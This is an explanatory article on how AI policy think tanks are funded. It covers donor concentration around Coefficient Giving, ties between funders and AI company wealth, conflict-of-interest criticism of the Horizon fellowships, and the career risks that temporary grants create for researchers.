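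Coefficient Giving agrees that the field needs more donors. It has said that it and its largest funder, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, account for a large share of AI safety philanthropy, and that other donors could correct their blind spots. As an example, it said it was slow to expand its technical safety grants as AI improved, and was glad that a smaller fund had already started.

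It also argued that who gives the money matters for think tanks in a way it doesn't for malaria nets, because a think tank's donors affect who will listen to it. Conservative groups benefit from having conservative donors, for example, and European groups from having European ones. Some conservative groups working on AI policy may not be a good fit for Good Ventures' funding. Many leading grantees also want less than half of their money to come from any one source.

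If a think tank won't take more than half its budget from Coefficient Giving, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept about one more dollar from Coefficient Giving. This is one reason Coefficient Giving says it can usually point outside donors to opportunities that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving made this estimate itself, in an appeal to donors.

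Other donors may not be fully independent of Coefficient Giving, which in October 2025 was advising more than 20 individuals on significant gifts to AI safety and security. A think tank could therefore have several donors but receive most of its grants on the recommendation of one group of advisers. It would still have other donors if Moskovitz stopped giving, but it could lose most of its grants if the advisers lost interest in its work.

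### Movement between grantees and funders

The same people are also involved with both funders and grantees. In 2021, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, received $2.2 million over a year and a half from Open Philanthropy for subjects such as immigration and science policy, rather than AI specifically. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* grant record also lists $9.3 million in general support over three years, from 2023.

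Caleb Watney co-founded IFP and was its co-CEO. In 2026 he moved to Coefficient Giving, where he oversees its US AI policy work, according to his staff page there. Toner had moved the other way, working at Open Philanthropy before she joined CSET's founding team.

This is to be expected in a field with few experts, and it is not evidence of wrongdoing. Someone who has run a think tank knows how a one-year grant affects hiring, and may well be a better grantmaker as a result. But a fellow who has worked with the person now assessing proposals has an advantage over a stranger, even if both sides behave well. If the two have fallen out, the fellow has few other funders to apply to.

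### Money from AI companies, their foundations and their staff

The fall in Coefficient Giving's expected share, from 74 to 56 percent, is partly due to the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million. The foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without its money, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 would be about 65 percent.

Much larger sums may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. That figure covers every cause, but 5 percent of it would exceed total funding for AI safety in 2026. Anthropic also plans to commit 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund. *Anthropic Has Set Aside 5 Percent for the Public* (Bailey, 2026) valued that stake at about $100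 billion if the company reaches its reported target valuation, though the fund may spend much of it on things other than AI policy.

If Coefficient Giving turns down a fellow's proposal on AI licensing, an Anthropic employee who has become rich might fund it, but that employee may still own shares whose value depends on the licensing rules. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares would also all have less to give after a crash in AI stocks, so ten of them offer a fellow less protection than ten donors with unrelated sources of wealth. Stan makes a similar point, that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth.

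Coefficient Giving is also tied to this wealth. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that in 2025 he transferred his stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can't profit personally from the stake now, but the charity still has more to give away if Anthropic does well. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grants for Open Philanthropy, was on Anthropic's board in 2023. A spokesperson said he had no financial interest in the company, and called the idea that money motivated the foundation or its grantees "misguided".

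Critics have treated such ties as evidence that Anthropic's interests shape policy research. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made this charge against organizations that warn about AI. The Washington Examiner's report on CSET described how Matheny recruited his former CSET colleague Ben Buchanan to the White House, where Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic later supported those limits. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

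CSET was already writing about chip export controls in 2020, before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, which is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic's interests were behind the policy. The Examiner itself noted that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

A company's own donations raise the conflict more directly. Google.org is among CSET's largest recent donors, and Google has a great deal at stake in AI regulation. The most often cited case of a think tank that relied on Google is New America, which broke with its Open Markets program in 2017. Google and Schmidt were among New America's biggest funders. Open Markets studied monopolies, and its director, Barry Lynn, criticized Google as one.

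In August 2017, New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, closed the program. Lynn said she did so because he had criticized Google. New America said Google had nothing to do with the decision, which it attributed to Lynn's working relationships with colleagues. According to GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, a spokesman added that New America would "categorically" refuse any funder's suggestion to fire someone.

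The closure and the donations are established, but the reason for the closure is disputed. Both accounts could be partly true, since a director who endangers an important gift may well have difficult relations with colleagues who depend on it. If New America's leaders were already worried about losing Google's support, Google would not have needed to ask for anything. Lynn's team continued as a separate think tank, the Open Markets Institute, but a single fellow who lost a post this way would have to find both a new institution and a new donor.

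## Building a career on temporary funding

When Barry Lynn left New America, his team went with him, but a research assistant whose grant ends usually leaves alone, often for a job outside think tanks.

### From assistant to program director

In principle, a think tank career has three steps. An assistant compiles data and reviews literature for an established researcher, then becomes a fellow with their own projects, and eventually directs a program. According to a 2021 guide to Washington think tank jobs, few people climb all three steps at one institution, and the step from assistant to fellow is the hardest. The guide draws on its authors' own years in policy work and on dozens of conversations.

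Project funding explains much of the shortage of mid-level research jobs at think tanks. A donor who pays $150,000 for a report on AI procurement wants a known expert to write it, and the expert needs someone to find documents, book speakers and track invoices. A mid-level researcher would cost nearly as much as the expert, but few donors would recognize the researcher's name. A program with two or three such grants also can't promise a mid-level researcher several years of salary.

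Assistants also get less practice at research than their title implies. One Council on Foreign Relations job advertisement listed scheduling, travel bookings, grant reports and reimbursements alongside research. At some think tanks, assistants ghostwrite for senior scholars, so they leave with little published under their own names.

Junior staff typically leave after two or three years for graduate school, government or other policy work. A University of Virginia careers page gives the same range for foreign policy research and says senior posts usually require doctoral-level education or extensive specialized expertise. Some junior staff would leave to get a doctorate however their posts were funded, but a program without lasting income can't hold a job open for them.

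Many program directors come from government without having held junior think tank jobs. Their main new duty is raising money. Suppose a program spends $1 million a year and is funded entirely by one-year grants of $150,000. It needs seven grants a year, and if donors accept a third of its proposals, the director has to submit 21, or about one every two and a half weeks. Donors want to talk to the person whose judgment they are paying for, so the director can't delegate all of this work to an assistant or a central office.

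Nobody seems to have measured how much of a senior researcher's week goes to fundraising. The closest figure is the CSIS senior AI fellow's 25 percent, which also covers several other duties. *Career Advice for Policy Researchers* recommends blocking out calendar time for long publications, because events, fundraising and management will otherwise fill the day.

### Why more money might not be enough

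An anonymous commenter on Schneider's 2022 proposal for more funding, who had spent years at a Washington think tank, agreed that there were too few junior posts. The commenter added that the posts are so short that junior researchers start looking for the next fellowship or job almost at once, and therefore work well below their ability.

The same commenter doubted that unrestricted money would solve the problem. Some senior scholars see training junior staff as a drain on their time, and would rather spend new money on other senior people or research trips. The commenter thought CNAS was the best at developing young researchers and Brookings was one of the weaker institutions, and suggested that funders avoid paying for junior posts at institutions that train people badly.

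This is one person's view and is several years old, but it fits with survey results on pay. *State of the Sector Report 2025* (Ulloa, Mendizabal and Terán, 2025) analyzed responses from 333 think tanks in 102 countries. Leaders earned more at think tanks with core funding, but entry-level pay was about the same with or without it. Fundraising was among the skills that think tanks most often said they lacked, whatever their size or funding structure.

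### Pay and layoffs since 2025

No survey appears to cover pay, contract length or turnover at Washington think tanks alone. Tufts University's undated careers page, *Introduction to Working in Policy and Research*, puts pay for most think tank research posts at $40,000 to $50,000, which is probably too low for Washington now.

American think tanks may have safer reserves than the worldwide average. On Think Tanks' *Reflections on the State of the Sector survey session* reports that 55 percent of think tanks in a group of English-speaking countries, including the US, had more than six months of reserves, while 22 percent of think tanks worldwide had none. But reserves protect the institution first, and its leaders may still let a fellow go when a grant ends.

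The clearest recent layoffs were at institutions that relied on the federal government. The US Institute of Peace dismissed nearly all its American staff in March 2025, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. Institute of Peace staff is laid off* (2025). The Wilson Center cut staff and canceled events after President Trump put it on a list for elimination, according to E&E News' *Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze*. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported that the Pentagon ended every task the Institute for Defense Analyses was doing for its weapons-testing office, which could lead to layoffs. These cases are weak evidence about programs funded by foundation grants, where a post can disappear without a layoff when a contract isn't renewed.

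### Externally paid fellowships

In an externally paid fellowship, a researcher works at a think tank while an outside organisation pays their salary. The nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known one in AI policy, placing specialists in AI, biotechnology and similar fields in think tanks, Congress and federal agencies. Horizon's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, was one of the people who had time to learn a new subject because of CSET's long grant.

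According to *Horizon Fellowship 2027 for Emerging Tech Experts (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026), fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March, then spend April and May approaching host organisations of their choice. Most receive several offers, and full-time work usually starts in the summer. Horizon pays the salary, and the host directs and supervises the work.

Horizon has raised its pay since the previous year's call, which Opportunity Desk (2025) published:

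| Level | Typical experience | 2026 cohort | 2027 cohort |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $75,000 | $78,000 |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $113,000 | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | Not offered | $190,000 or more |

Fellows in the 2027 cohort also get $17,000 toward benefits and $3,000 for professional development. A junior fellow may well earn more than an assistant on the host's payroll.

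The placements are short. Grantable lists terms of six months for junior fellows and twelve for fellows in the 2026 cohort, with a possible second term. The 2027 call offers up to two years. Fellows can also change hosts, for example by moving from a think tank to Congress for the second year, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*.

Horizon has to raise its own money too. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million from 11 funders in tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, gave $11.8 million (39 percent). The next two funders gave $14 million between them, but they pass on money for other donors, so the filings don't show whose it was.

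Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* states that everyone who had completed the Horizon fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors, though, and its figure leaves out anyone who quit early. People who apply for such a fellowship also tend to want a policy career already. The figure doesn't show how many think tank fellows got a salaried post at their host, which a candidate hoping to stay there would need to know.

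### The conflict-of-interest criticism

The October 2023 Politico report that described CSET's reliance on one donor also found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks (summarized in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). The three senators closest to Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related subject. Many of Politico's sources called this a conflict of interest, and critics feared, as they did with CSET, that Congress would neglect more immediate problems.

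Horizon replied that it does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology, and that hosts direct the fellows' work. This answers the charge that Horizon gives fellows instructions, but it addresses the selection problem less fully, because an office with no other AI specialist will depend on the fellow's judgment about which risks matter.

The criticism has continued in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, where Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight objected to fellows working on policies in which their funder has an interest. The article's main example was Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether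 the fellow had helped with the bill.

According to the same article, though, Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and Heritage had also taken fellows. Some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. So Horizon does not seem to enforce a single view, but fellows who disagree about policy could still make AI a bigger subject in the offices they join.

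Readers can at least judge a think tank fellow's published work for themselves, as long as the host discloses who paid for it, which they can't do with a private memo to a senator.

### What happens when the free salary ends

Program directors usually have more ideas than money, so they can easily accept a newcomer who costs them nothing, and who then avoids a hiring round with perhaps hundreds of applicants. People can also arrange their own foundation grant, though the host may want a contribution for office space, computing and editing. This contribution is $5,000 to $35,000 a year, according to the 2021 guide.

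When the fellowship ends, the host has no grant to renew because it never had a budget for the post. Keeping a fellow on a $130,000 salary would cost the program almost $200,000 a year at the rates assumed in the earlier worked budget. The program could instead take another free fellow every year, but the mid-level post would still be unfunded. How often this happens is unknown.

Six months is also little time. A new arrival may need two or three months to become useful, which leaves about as long to publish something before the salary stops. Ideally the host would start looking for further funding in the first month, before it knows how good the fellow's work is.

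Horizon also offers financial support to mid-career professionals who need to bridge a gap of three to twelve months between posts while moving into AI policy, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

### Ways out of repeated fundraising

A government official doesn't have to find a donor, but loses most of the freedom to publish and much of the time to think. In Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government*, Todd Moss, a former State Department official who now runs an energy think tank, says that in office he received a stream of summaries, usually a page or less. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won’t matter* warns that staff in Congress and the White House work long hours and that some jobs require or rule out a party affiliation. Government jobs are also less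 secure than they were. The federal workforce shrank by 12.3 percent between September 2024 and February 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), and Brookings found that the Washington area lost 14.3 percent of its federal jobs in 2025.

A tenured university professor has hard money and can criticize almost anyone. But tenured posts are scarce and take years of training, and professors face pressure to work on questions that journals will publish. Moss argued that publications and methods determine what academics study, whereas officials want answers to a few urgent questions. A professor's memo on chip licensing could change a rule without helping their promotion. Policy centers inside universities often rely on grants anyway, as CSET does.

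An AI company will usually pay a policy researcher more than a think tank would, and it can fund the position from revenue. But the researcher can't expect to publish work attacking the company's position, and may still be associated with the company after leaving. Lazzaro, summarizing the Politico report, noted that a fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI.

**Centrally funded institutes** suit researchers who want to spend their time on research. Those researchers still have to accept the leaders' agenda and, at Heritage, publicly support the institution's position. A central budget can also fail all at once, as it did at the US Institute of Peace. Ulloa and colleagues concluded that core funding guarantees neither growth nor strategic stability.

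**Paid newsletters.** No single donor can easily silence a writer with thousands of subscribers. But to earn $130,000 from $100 annual subscriptions, after assumed fees of 13 percent, a writer needs about 1,500 paying readers, and must buy health insurance from that income. If a third of them cancel each year, the writer must find 500 replacements. Recruiting subscribers is also fundraising, and it rewards frequent short pieces over a report that takes nine months.

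Despite the cuts, government seems the most useful of these for someone early in their career, because think tanks value government experience when they hire directors. A newsletter makes more sense for a researcher who already has a following.

### Questions to ask before accepting a post

A candidate should ask these after receiving an offer and before signing, and get the important answers in writing:

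- **How many months of my salary do you already have?** A "permanent" post may have ten months of money behind it. Pledges and pending proposals don't count.
- **Who is paying?** One donor, three donors and the central budget carry different risks. If an outside fellowship pays, ask whether the host has any plan to fund the post afterwards.
- **Who has to renew the money, and when?** If it is the new fellow, ask how much they must raise, who will introduce them to donors, and what happened to the last person whose grant ended.
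- **What overhead do you charge?** A fellow who raises $150,000 needs to know how much of it will reach their salary.
- **Who approves what I publish?** Ask whether donors see drafts, whether the institution takes positions, and whether it has ever declined to publish a finished report.
- **Can the grant move with me?** The institution, rather than the fellow, is normally the legal recipient. A fellow who leaves may need both the donor and the old employer to agree to a transfer, and without one may have to start raising money again from nothing.
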